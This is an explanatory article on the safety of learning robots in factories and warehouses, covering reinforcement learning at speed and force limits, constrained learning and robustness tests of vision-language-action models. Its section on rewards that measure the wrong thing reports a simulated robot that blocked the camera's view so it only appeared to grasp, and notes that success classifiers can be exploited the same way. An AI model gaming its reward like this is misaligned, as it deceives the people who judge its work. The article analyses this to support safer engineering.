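# Safety of robots that learn in factories and warehouses

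## Industrial robots and what learning changes

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, bolted to the floor or mounted on a mobile base, that does work such as welding car bodies, loading machine tools or sorting parcels. It usually has six motor-driven joints and carries a tool at its end, such as a gripper or a set of suction cups. The arm, its tool, the workpieces, the surrounding machines and the safeguards (fences, gate switches, light curtains, laser scanners) make up a robot cell. For most of the industry's history, engineers programmed a robot's movements in advance, tested them and left them unchanged, and much of the safety engineering around the arm was based on this practice. Some factories and warehouses now use arms whose movements come partly or wholly from machine learning, which is software that engineers fit to data instead of writing step by step. Such an arm can move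 in ways nobody specified, and its movements can change after an update.

### One pick in a conventional cell

Suppose an arm must take a metal part out of a bin and set it on a conveyor. The job starts with the task program, a list of instructions in the robot maker's own language: wait for the signal that a bin is in place, move to a point above it, descend, close the gripper, check that it holds something, lift, move to the conveyor, open the gripper. An engineer sets the positions beforehand, often by guiding the arm to each one and storing it. If the parts lie loose, a camera may be used to locate the next one and shift the stored pick point to match, but the program still sets the order of the moves and the general route.

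A motion planner turns each instruction into a path. It calculates where every joint should be at intervals of a few milliseconds, keeping each joint within its speed and acceleration limits. The drives, which are the electronics that power the motors, then compare each joint's measured angle with the commanded one and adjust the current to correct any difference.

The safety controller is outside this chain. It is a separate computer, or a separately built part of the robot's controller, wired to the gate switches, scanners and emergency-stop buttons. It holds no information about parts or bins. If someone opens the gate halfway through the pick, it stops the arm, whatever the task program was about to do next. Stopping the arm when the gate opens is a safety function, meaning that its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, and standards set the level of reliability it must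 meet.

### The same pick with a learned policy

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next command. The task program is a simple policy that an engineer can read line by line. A learned policy comes from training on data or through trial and error, and it is often a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that mean little to a reader.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell of this kind at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms must pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, tuck it into the free space in a cardboard box and press it flat so that the box closes. Cameras on the arms' wrists and the cell's frame send images to a neural network on an industrial PC. The network outputs a short sequence of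 movements at a time and computes the next sequence while the arms carry out the current one.

When the network replaces the task program, it computes the arm's route from camera images instead of following a list of points. The motion can therefore change if a bag lies slightly further left or the plastic reflects light differently. The Siemens team added light panels and fixtures to limit this variation. A test run of a learned cell shows only one of many possible paths, whereas a programmed cell will roughly repeat its test path in later runs.

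The safety controller can stay the same when a neural network replaces the arm's program, but only if the safeguards never depended on how the old program moved the arm. A gate switch works the same way whether a programmer or a neural network supplied the last command. However, an engineer may have placed a fence close to the arm because the program never sent it that way, or assumed a low speed because the program set one. The program then became part of the protection, perhaps without the engineer noticing, and replacing it removes that protection even though every safety device still works. Zhu and colleagues do not describe the safety controller in Erlangen, so their study is evidence about the learned part of the cell only.

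A robot can also use learning for just one step of its task. Amazon's Robin arms lift parcels one by one from jumbled piles on a conveyor and pass them to mobile robots. According to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023), a learned model ranks the possible picks by their estimated chance of success, and the system then checks the most promising ones for collisions. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet handles up to 6 million packages a day.

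A later version uses a second model to adjust proposed picks as well as rank them. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real picks, repeatedly added random noise to each, and scored the resulting versions with the existing success model. They then trained the new model to predict the direction from a worse version towards a better one. It outputs three numbers, two for shifting the contact point and one for turning the tool. In test cells built around a FANUC arm, the share of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, over a million picks with each method. With either method, no candidate pick passed the checks for feasible motion and collision in about 4.5% of cases. A bad output from this model can cause a dropped parcel, but the model is much less able than the Siemens network to send the arm somewhere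 odd, because the pick still has to pass those checks.

### Ways of learning a policy

Imitation learning derives a policy from recorded demonstrations, as in the Siemens cell. Operators steered the two arms by hand, using the tracking of a virtual-reality headset, and recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in all. The team used them to adapt π0.5, a network that its developer had already trained on many other robot tasks. The policy could not learn what the operators could not demonstrate well. A person would shake the bag to settle its contents, but the shaking was hard to steer consistently, and a network without memory handles repeated motions badly. The team therefore dropped the shaking and relied on gravity to settle the contents. The final success rate was lower than the team had hoped.

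Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The robot attempts the task, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training software changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The trials can take place in simulation or on the real machine. According to The Robot Report, the Shanghai firm AgiBot has demonstrated a system that learns on real machines, using a pilot production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. Payne (2025), in *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, relays the claim that robots there learn new skills within tens of minutes. These are the company's own statements about one pilot line. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's umbrella body, describes reinforcement learning in its position paper on AI as "still emerging in industrial settings".

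A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. The term describes what the network does, not how it learned, so it can overlap with labels for training methods. The Siemens policy, for example, is a vision-language-action model that learned by imitation. *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (2026) describes a warehouse use. The starting model had been trained mainly on data from robot arms, and was trained further in a forklift simulation and then on 0.8 hours of real forklift demonstrations. Four variants of the model were tested in a total of 72 unloading trials. The forklift was built at 1/14 scale, partly because early mistakes do less harm at that size, so the trials don't show how the system would perform on a full-size, loaded forklift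 in a warehouse aisle.

### Frozen, updated and continually learning policies

For whoever has to approve a cell, it matters at least as much when the learning stops.

A robot with a frozen policy stops learning before delivery. The supplier trains and tests the network, and nothing at the customer's site changes its parameters afterwards. The arm's movements can still vary, because new images produce new motions. Networks of the π0.5 type also start each calculation from random numbers, so even the same image may not produce exactly the same movement. Writing as IFR's press officer, Heer warns in *Safety and security demand robust governance* that learning robots "don't always behave the same way twice", which can also be true of a robot that finished learning long ago.

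A policy that is updated periodically stays fixed between updates. The Erlangen team updated its policy this way over roughly two weeks. They gathered demonstrations under easy conditions, retrained, tested, and moved to harder conditions only when the policy succeeded in at least 70% of attempts. Between rounds, they added 242 demonstrations of recovery from mistakes such as failed grasps. Each retraining put a different policy into the same cell, with the same arms and fixtures.

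A continually learning policy changes while the robot works, so it is different by the end of a shift. Product descriptions seldom make clear whether a system learns this way. AgiBot describes its system as a step toward "self-evolving" industrial systems, but Ubergizmo (2025) reports that the robot, once trained, runs on its own and retrains only when the product or the surroundings change. By that account, it has an updated policy rather than a continually learning one, although the update is unusual in that it happens on the production line and takes minutes. Amazon says that DeepFleet, the model that directs traffic among its mobile robots, "learns and improves over time". That could mean a new version every few months or an adjustment every night, and an assessor would need to know which.

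### How many robots there are, and how many of them learn

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes the standard count of industrial robots each autumn. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (IFR, 2026) reports 5 million in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Over 600,000 were newly installed that year, 59% of them in China. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026. It counts professional service robots separately and reports almost 250,000 sales of them in 2025, including 117,000 machines for transport and logistics (IFR, 2026).

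Amazon announced its one-millionth robot on 30 June 2025, in a network of more than 300 sites. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still gives the total as over a million and adds that the company expects its stock of arms to more than double this year. BTW Media points out that most of the million move shelves or packages, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that many of them run in areas closed to staff. Adding Amazon's million to the IFR's five million would therefore mix arms with self-driving carts.

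How much of this stock runs on learned control is unknown. IFR's published totals do not sort robots by how their motion is generated, and no other reliable count has turned up. The nearest official figure, from Eurostat and relayed by the documentation centre CDE Almería, is that 0.9% of EU enterprises used AI in 2023 to let machines move by their own decisions. That figure is old, counts firms instead of robots, and includes drones and self-driving vehicles. Sales of humanoid robots suggest that adoption is at an early stage. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports IFR's figure of about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, and says that many of the buyers wanted them to generate training data, not to do a job. A census would also have to define learned control. A Robin arm, for example, chooses its parcel with a learned model and then puts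 the pick through ordinary collision checks, so it could reasonably be counted either way.

### What "unexpected" can mean

People who write about learning robots often call their behaviour unexpected, and the word covers situations that have little to do with each other.

Behaviour that a robot was deliberately taught can still surprise a bystander. The team at the Erlangen cell collected 199 demonstrations in a round meant to teach the policy to reposition awkward bags. A worker who sees the arm nudge a bag across the bin before grasping it might conclude that something has gone wrong. That surprise is a hazard of sorts, because people decide where to stand and reach based on what they think a machine will do next. Heer writes that workers may assume a predictability that no longer exists.

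A robot's behaviour can also surprise its developer. In 23% of the failed attempts in the hardest Erlangen trials, the policy grasped several bags at once, which nobody had trained it to do, because it could not tell where one transparent bag ended and the next began. The team sorted the failures into categories, so a double grasp in the next version would no longer be unexpected. Other behaviour is harder to anticipate, because deep networks can produce results that their own developers cannot explain.

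Finally, a robot's behaviour can violate the assumptions of the safety assessment, in which the firm that builds the cell lists the hazards, estimates each risk and chooses a protective measure. Suppose the assessment assumes that the arm may reach any point in its range, at top speed, with anything the gripper can hold, and so a fence keeps people out. A double grasp or a strange swing may then surprise the developer, but the assessment still holds. Now suppose the assessment assumes that people enter the cell twice a week, but a new policy drops things so often that they go in every hour. The estimate of risk is then wrong, even if no single motion looks odd. Li and colleagues note that at Amazon a parcel that lands outside the conveyor calls for human intervention, so dropped goods can bring people near the arm.

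This last sense of "unexpected" is the only one that means the risk assessment missed something. The same can happen with a programmed arm. If the assessment overlooks the cleaner who reaches under the fence, it is incomplete no matter how exactly the arm repeats its path.

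## How trial-and-error learning pushes a robot to its limits

Reinforcement learning is likely to produce motion that a risk assessment did not allow for. While a robot arm is learning, it has to try commands whose results nobody knows. After training, the policy often uses the fastest or most forceful motion that its limits permit, because that motion earns the highest reward.

### One training loop on an arm

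In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms to assemble parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard. One task was to push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard.

The state is what the policy receives at one instant: images from two wrist cameras, the tool's position and speed, and the forces on it. The action is a velocity command that moves the tool along three axes and rotates it about them. The policy issues a new command ten times a second. The reward is 1 when the card is fully in the slot and 0 otherwise. An attempt lasts at most 100 commands, or ten seconds. A scripted motion then resets the arm for the next attempt.

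Since almost every command earns 0, the training software has to work out which earlier motions deserve credit for a success. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward that follows if the arm takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) stands for this estimate. After each command, the software has a better-informed figure to compare it with:

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The discount factor γ is 0.97 in this task, so a reward loses 3% of its value for every command before it arrives. The software adjusts the critic to shrink the difference between the two figures, and adjusts the policy to make actions with a high Q more likely. Over thousands of commands, credit for a seated card spreads backwards from the final push to the alignment before it, and then to the approach. Training the memory-card policy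 took 32,000 commands and an hour and a half, including resets and pauses.

### Why the arm must try motions with unknown results

The critic's estimates can be accurate only for motions that resemble something in its data. Suppose the arm has succeeded a few times by lowering the card slowly from directly above. A tilted approach might be quicker, or it might crack the slot, and the data don't show which. If the policy always repeats its best-known motion, the robot never collects the data needed to find out. Exploration means deliberately trying other actions to learn what they do. Engineers can rule out motions they know to be harmful, but if they ruled out every motion with an unknown result, the arm couldn't learn anything new.

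Robots often explore by adding random noise to their commands. The policy in the memory-card task outputs a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) for each command, and the software draws the command from it. The training objective includes a bonus for keeping the curve wide, so the policy doesn't settle on one motion too early.

Even small noise produces large deviations if it runs for long enough. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s is added to a velocity command ten times a second, an eight-hour shift contains 288,000 noisy commands. The probability of a deviation greater than 0.4 m/s, or four standard deviations, is about 0.0063%, so about 18 commands per shift will deviate by that much. Nearly 780 will deviate by more than 0.3 m/s, and about one every six shifts by more than 0.5 m/s. A Gaussian distribution has no largest value, so only a hard limit applied after the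 noise is added can set a maximum.

Most of those 18 commands wouldn't hurt anyone. Each lasts a tenth of a second, the arm's inertia smooths it out, and about half slow the arm down. But they occur more than twice an hour, so an assessor can't dismiss them as rare events.

By the same arithmetic, learning from fewer trials is safer because it produces fewer large deviations. At this noise level, the 32,000 commands of the memory-card task would include about two deviations above 0.4 m/s. Earlier methods needed far more practice. The grasping system QT-Opt, for example, learned from over 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Robots also learn poorly from noise alone. When Luo and colleagues removed all human help from three of their tasks, the success rate was 0% in each.

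### Why the best-scoring motion is often at a limit

Suppose a robot arm carries a part over a distance D at speed v, and the reward is minus the time taken, −D/v. A higher speed always gives a higher reward, so the best speed is the arm's maximum. The best speed can be lower only if another term in the reward gets worse with speed. For example, if an engineer adds a wear penalty of kv², the best speed becomes the cube root of D/(2k). But if k is small enough, this value exceeds the arm's maximum, and the best speed is still the maximum.

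A discount factor can favour speed even when the reward has no explicit term for it. In the memory-card task, the value of a future success was multiplied by 0.97 for each command needed to reach it. A policy trained by imitation took 8.3 seconds on average, or 83 commands, so a success was worth 0.97⁸³, or about 0.08, at the start of the attempt. The policy trained by reinforcement learning took 4.8 seconds, which made a success worth about 0.23, nearly three times as much.

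Trial-and-error learning can also push contact force and position to their limits. If a firmer push seats a connector more reliably, the policy will learn to push harder until the extra force lowers the reward. With a memory card, that happens when too much force tilts the card in the gripper and the attempt fails. A hand between the gripper and the slot won't limit the force this way unless the reward or a separate safeguard accounts for it. Similarly, the shortest route around a post passes as close to the post as the rules allow.

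One training method can produce extreme commands even without a reward for speed. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that divides an action's probability among better-than-expected actions by its overall probability, then raises the result to a power β. An action that is 1.5 times as likely among the better ones gets a weight of 1.5 when β is 1, but 7.6 when β is 5. High values of β can push several commands to the extremes of their ranges at once and produce aggressive behaviour. The team instead relied mainly on a stricter threshold for what counts as a better action.

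A policy that has learned to save time may run a robot arm at its maximum allowed speed in every cycle, whereas an arm programmed by an engineer may rarely reach that speed. A risk assessment of the learned policy should therefore treat the maximum as the normal operating speed.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A reward is a measurement of success, and a policy can raise it without doing the job. *Learning from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a well-known example. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The training software worked correctly, but the reward depended on how the scene looked from one angle.

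Physical arms have the same weakness when cameras supply the reward. For most of their tasks, Luo and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize success, typically from about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate. The one for the memory card task was 97% accurate, and if that error rate had held throughout training, it would have misjudged about 960 of the 32,000 moments. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but a repeatable error is more serious because the robot can learn to return to a pose that the classifier mistakes for success.

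The team collected extra images of false successes for some tasks and retrained the classifier on them. They also added a small penalty for opening or closing the gripper needlessly. Both steps are precautions against exploitation on real arms rather than evidence that it happened, and the OpenAI example comes from simulation. Having a person judge each attempt removes the classifier's errors, but people can also be fooled, as OpenAI's human judges were. Any judge, human or software, needs to be able to see whether the robot has actually done the task.

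### Recent training on real arms

Luo and colleagues combined trial and error with human help. Each task usually began with 20 to 30 demonstrations. An operator then watched the arm learn and took over with a hand-held 3D mouse, often at first and less as the policy improved. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took 6. The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on nearly every task, while imitation learning averaged 49.7%. Even after 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The success rate also doesn't show how often the arm made hard contact while completing a task.

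A limit on force protected the equipment in the contact tasks. The arm's low-level controller works like a damped spring between the tool's actual position and its target, so a distant target produces a strong pull. The team capped the gap between the two at a distance Δ. The force from the spring and damper then can't exceed

k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f

where k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the controller's 1,000 updates a second. With an illustrative stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a Δ of one centimetre, the spring term stays below 20 newtons whatever the policy commands. The damping term is a much looser bound, for a target that jumps across its whole permitted range in a thousandth of a second. In two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, the policy commanded forces directly. There was no target position, so this cap did not apply.

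Amin and colleagues work at Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the π0.5 network used in Erlangen. They trained a successor, π∗0.6, to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes for a factory. The reward was −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty for failure, so working slowly lowered the score. For the boxes, each round of training used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which an expert intervened. Between rounds, the team retrained the network from the original pre-trained version each time to avoid gradual drift.

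The hourly output of boxes fell after the first round of training and had doubled by the end of the second. Updating a policy from real experience can therefore make it worse before it gets better, so someone has to decide which version the robots should use. On the hardest tasks, training on the robots roughly halved the failure rate. The trials relied on a starting policy that already behaved reasonably, on human corrections, and on exploration that stayed close to what the policy already did. They measured performance by success and hourly output, neither of which shows how hard the arms hit things.

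A method that Physical Intelligence released in March 2026 learns faster by changing less. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, in *RL Token*, freeze the large network and train a small one to adjust its proposed movements. The small network seeks actions that maximise

Q(a) − β‖a − ã‖²

where ã is the frozen network's proposal, a is the adjusted action, and β now sets the price of moving away from the proposal. Within hours of practice, the hardest phase of some tasks ran up to three times as fast, and success at a difficult screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%. A person labelled each attempt as a success or failure and could intervene.

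The penalty keeps most exploration near familiar motion, but it sets no hard limit. The small network will move further from the proposal whenever the critic predicts enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty, and a critic trained on little data can predict wrongly.

*BEE* (2026) varies the strength of this kind of restraint. It learns from human corrections how people would change a proposed action, then keeps the policy close to those corrections in directions where they are consistent and loosens the restraint where they vary. It reports 91.2% average success, against 57.5% for the RL Token method, though the comparison comes from BEE's developers. Loosening the restraint is sensible for learning the task, but corrections may vary because people find a movement hard to steer, so variation doesn't show that the movement is safe.

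### A limit on the average cost

Engineers can also write a limit into the learning problem. Alongside the reward r, they define a cost c, such as 1 whenever the contact force passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Constrained reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

where Σ adds up the values over one attempt, E is the average over many attempts, and d is the permitted cost.

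A limit on an average still allows individual violations. If the limit is 0.01 violations per attempt, an arm that makes 1,000 attempts in a shift can exceed the force threshold in ten of them and stay within the limit. If the limit is instead on average excess force, a policy that exceeds the threshold by 1 newton in every attempt has the same average as one that exceeds it by 200 newtons once in every 200 attempts, although only the second is likely to injure someone.

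Setting d, the limit on average cost, to zero rules out violations in theory, because costs can't be negative and so can't cancel out. In practice, the software has to estimate the average from a finite number of attempts. After 1,000 attempts without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The usual solution method subtracts the cost, multiplied by a penalty weight λ, from the reward. It raises λ while the measured cost is above d, so the penalty increases only after violations have occurred, which on a physical arm are real impacts.

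A rule that applies in each state can be stricter than one that applies only on average. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) applies the λ method state by state, though its purpose is to learn from imperfect human corrections. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) checks each command during training before the arm carries it out. A safety critic estimates the chance of a later violation, and the system blocks the command if that estimate is too high or if the critic has too little evidence. A recovery policy, trained beforehand on human demonstrations that start close to failure, then moves the arm away before learning resumes.

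In tests on two simulated tasks and a real USB insertion, this method reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with earlier recovery methods. Shithil and Liu do not claim to guarantee zero violations. Unsafe events remain partly because the critic discounts distant danger. For example, with a discount of 0.9 per command, a collision that is certain to happen 20 commands later scores only 0.12, so a system with a higher threshold would let the arm continue for a while.

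Blocking unfamiliar commands also limits exploration. This was acceptable in these tests, since the method had the highest final success rate of those compared. It might not be acceptable in a harder task where the only good solution lies far from the existing data.

### Simulation, slower motion, takeover and freezing

A robot trained in simulation makes its early mistakes there rather than on the hardware. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a policy inside a learned video model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each movement, and uses the predicted probability of contact as the cost. Across five tasks on a real arm, the policy had the highest average success of the methods tested. However, this approach protects the robot only if the predictions are accurate, and training reinforces any behavior that earns reward by exploiting a prediction error. Shithil and Liu warn that learned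 models with few examples of unsafe contact can classify dangerous actions as safe in unfamiliar situations.

Simulation can also check individual motions before the arm carries them out. Burn, Short and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics*, propose testing each planned motion in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the cell, before passing the motion to a conventional controller. They say the concept still needs experimental validation.

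Limits on speed, force and space constrain the real arm even when the critic is wrong. *Q-OIL* (2026) uses software to clip every commanded motion to a box around the work area. It also prevents the policy from rotating the wrist, though the reason was to make the arm easier to steer by hand. A limit set in the learning software can still fail if that software or the computer running it fails. A policy that learned at half speed also has no data on how a part swings or slips at full speed, so raising the speed limit later amounts to a new round of exploration.

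Human takeover works best when the arm moves slowly enough for a person to anticipate a problem. If an operator needs half a second to react, a policy running at ten commands a second will issue five commands in that time. For the Jenga task, Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical and used recorded demonstrations instead. Amin and colleagues add that interventions disrupt the task and that even experts can't intervene with consistent quality. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives part of the job to a learned agent that decides when to intervene, and keeps a human override separate from that agent.

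Training can also bring people close to the arm more often than production would. In the cable-clipping task of Luo and colleagues, a person reset the scene between attempts. Training took 28,000 commands, with at most 120 per attempt, so there must have been over 230 resets in an hour and a quarter, or about one every 20 seconds. A fence that suits a finished cell may be impractical when someone has to reach in that often, and that person's safety depends on the arm staying still.

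Freezing the policy before use ends exploration, and the operator can switch off the added noise. But the policy keeps what it learned from the reward, including any tendency to work at the speed cap or press as hard as the controller allows. The frozen policy needs its own tests, because tests run before freezing, with noise or with a supervisor ready to step in, evaluated a different system from the one that will run alone.

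## How trained robots behave in conditions they were not trained for

A policy that has stopped learning can still go wrong when its surroundings change. For example, an arm might learn to move parcels from a bin to a conveyor using demonstrations from one warehouse in winter. By June, a large customer has switched from brown boxes to glossy white bags, the afternoon sun throws a bright streak across the bin, and someone has knocked the camera three degrees to the left. The policy has not changed, but the images no longer resemble its training data. Researchers use the term distribution shift when a policy in use meets situations that were rare or absent in training.

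A grasp that held a rigid box may let a bag slip, because bags sag. Glare can hide the edge of a parcel or look like an edge. If the camera turns by three degrees, every object one metre away appears about 5 centimetres from its true position, which is enough for a gripper to close beside a parcel. Changes that a camera cannot see also matter. Burn and colleagues note that imitation learning may perform worse when the contact between tool and object differs from the demonstrations.

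### Why the policy still issues a command

A neural network that controls a robot arm computes each command by multiplying and adding the numbers in its input, so it produces a command for any image of the right size, even a black one. This calculation does not compare the image with the training data. Engineers can add a separate monitor to detect unfamiliar conditions, but without one, the arm's controller carries out the velocity command as usual.

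Some policies output a bell curve, as in the memory-card task. The training software fitted the width of that curve to the training images. On an unfamiliar image, the curve can be just as narrow, which looks like confidence, even when its centre is in the wrong place.

Changed instructions can have a similar effect. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks and changed the instructions to name a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on a set of object-handling tasks when it received no instruction. It had apparently learned which motion went with which scene. An operator who typed a new instruction could see the arm move smoothly to the wrong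 item.

### How small mistakes compound

A policy that learned by imitation can also create unfamiliar conditions through its own mistakes. The demonstrations show only the states that a competent operator reached. If the policy moves the gripper a few millimetres too far, the next image shows a position slightly outside the demonstrations. The next command is then less reliable and may take the gripper further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the resulting loss of performance, and it grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

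J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of an attempt, π is the learned policy, π* is the expert's policy and T is the number of steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

At ten commands a second, a robot takes 100 steps in ten seconds. If its error rate is 0.001 per step and mistakes do not compound, it makes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per attempt on average, or one in every ten attempts. If mistakes compound, the worst-case bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes per attempt.

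The average reaches the full 10 mistakes per attempt only if all the error falls on the first step. The policy then goes wrong immediately in one attempt out of ten and never recovers, making 100 mistakes in that attempt. If a mistake is equally likely at every step and the policy still never recovers, the average is about 4.9. Either way, around nine attempts in ten contain no mistake at all. A short test could therefore miss the problem, because the compounding mistakes are concentrated in a few attempts.

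The bound assumes that each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, which human operators don't. A scuffed box and a crushed hand count as equal mistakes unless someone assigns them different costs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) limits the extra cost to the smaller of εH² and H, where ε is the error rate and H is the number of steps, because an attempt can't contain more mistakes than steps. With an error rate of 0.01, the worst-case extra cost for 100 steps is already 100, the maximum possible.

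Robots often do better on real tasks because many mistakes are reversible. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε if the policy's error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. With u = 5, the example gives 0.5 mistakes per attempt instead of 10. If a bag slips, u is small because the arm can regrasp it, but the arm can't undo dropping a glass jar.

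Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to lower the error rate in those states. The learned policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the training software adds these examples to the data and retrains the policy. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The 242 demonstrations of recovery that the Erlangen team added between rounds had a similar purpose. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. On a real arm, the early rounds can give control of the hardware to a policy that still makes many mistakes. According to the 2020 analysis, asking the expert for more labels also can't improve on plain imitation in the worst case.

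A robot arm's joint speed can take any value in a range, so a learned policy almost never matches the expert's exactly. If every difference counts as a mistake, nearly every step is a mistake, and an error bound based on how often the policy makes mistakes is not useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that in this setting errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that seem easy to control, when the expert and the learned policy are both simple. More sophisticated policies may reduce the effect, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid it. An operator who repeats one neat motion may therefore provide worse training data than one who varies it.

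### Robustness tests of vision-language-action models

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many recent models succeed in over 90% of attempts. Fei and colleagues tested ten models, six of which scored that high, by changing one aspect of the simulation at a time. The table shows success rates, in percent, for OpenVLA-OFT, for a version of it without a wrist camera, and for π0, an earlier network from the developer of π0.5.

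| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | Without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Fixed camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting changed | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background changed | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

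Lighting changes, which included stronger highlights on shiny surfaces, reduced performance much less than a moved camera or a new starting pose. Fei and colleagues attribute this largely to the wrist camera, whose close view changes little with the light. When they blacked out the fixed camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. The test moved only the fixed camera, so it doesn't show what happens when someone knocks the wrist camera out of position.

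The changes that the paper describes as modest vary greatly in size. Some turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, while others doubled its distance or moved it far around the scene. A warehouse manager therefore can't use the average of 59.7% to predict the effect of a slight knock to the camera. The results for objects are easier to apply. Several models still performed well with extra clutter, but performance dropped sharply when the target was moved somewhere new, which suggests that they had partly memorised positions.

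A warehouse can change in several ways at once, with new bags and a moved camera, for example. Fei and colleagues tested the robot control model OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, and it succeeded less often than it would have if the effects of the changes were independent. Testing each change separately can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

More varied training data helped with some changes much more than others. Researchers retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs from altered simulations. On the full benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in a new pose.

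*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that copes much better with a new starting pose. It expresses each movement relative to what it currently observes, instead of in fixed room coordinates. It succeeded in 66.0% of tasks with a new starting pose and 69.7% with a moved camera, though the retrained OpenVLA-OFT still did better when the camera moved. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the altered ones without extra training. On the standard object-handling tasks, it succeeded in all 500 attempts, but on the altered versions it failed in about one attempt out of six.

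The size of a disturbance can matter as much as its type. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 at three levels of severity. Moving the camera further lowered the success rate from 63% to 46% and then 29%. Adding more noise to the reported position of the tool, as a faulty sensor might, lowered the success rate from 59.5% to 16.5%. Changes in brightness had almost no effect. More typing errors in the instruction lowered success from 61% to 42.5%, so this model seems to depend on the instruction, unlike the models that ignored instructions in 2025.

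These LIBERO results all come from simulation, and a real arm is also subject to slipping, wear and delays. The scores also don't distinguish between kinds of failure, so an arm that stops short of the object counts the same as one that sweeps everything off the table.

### What published models document for industrial use

Factories need more than robustness from a learned policy. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, assessed how well published research covers the other requirements. A robotic foundation model is a network trained on broad data that can adapt to many tasks or robots, and vision-language-action models are one type. The team reviewed 125 works on industrial robotics, grouped the requirements they found under eleven headings, such as safety, real-time performance and cost,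 and turned them into 149 criteria.

The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5.1, to check 324 models against every criterion, for a total of 48,276 yes-or-no decisions. GPT-5.1 made each decision from the text and figures of one paper, without any robot tests. It considered one criterion at a time and had instructions to answer no when the evidence was unclear.

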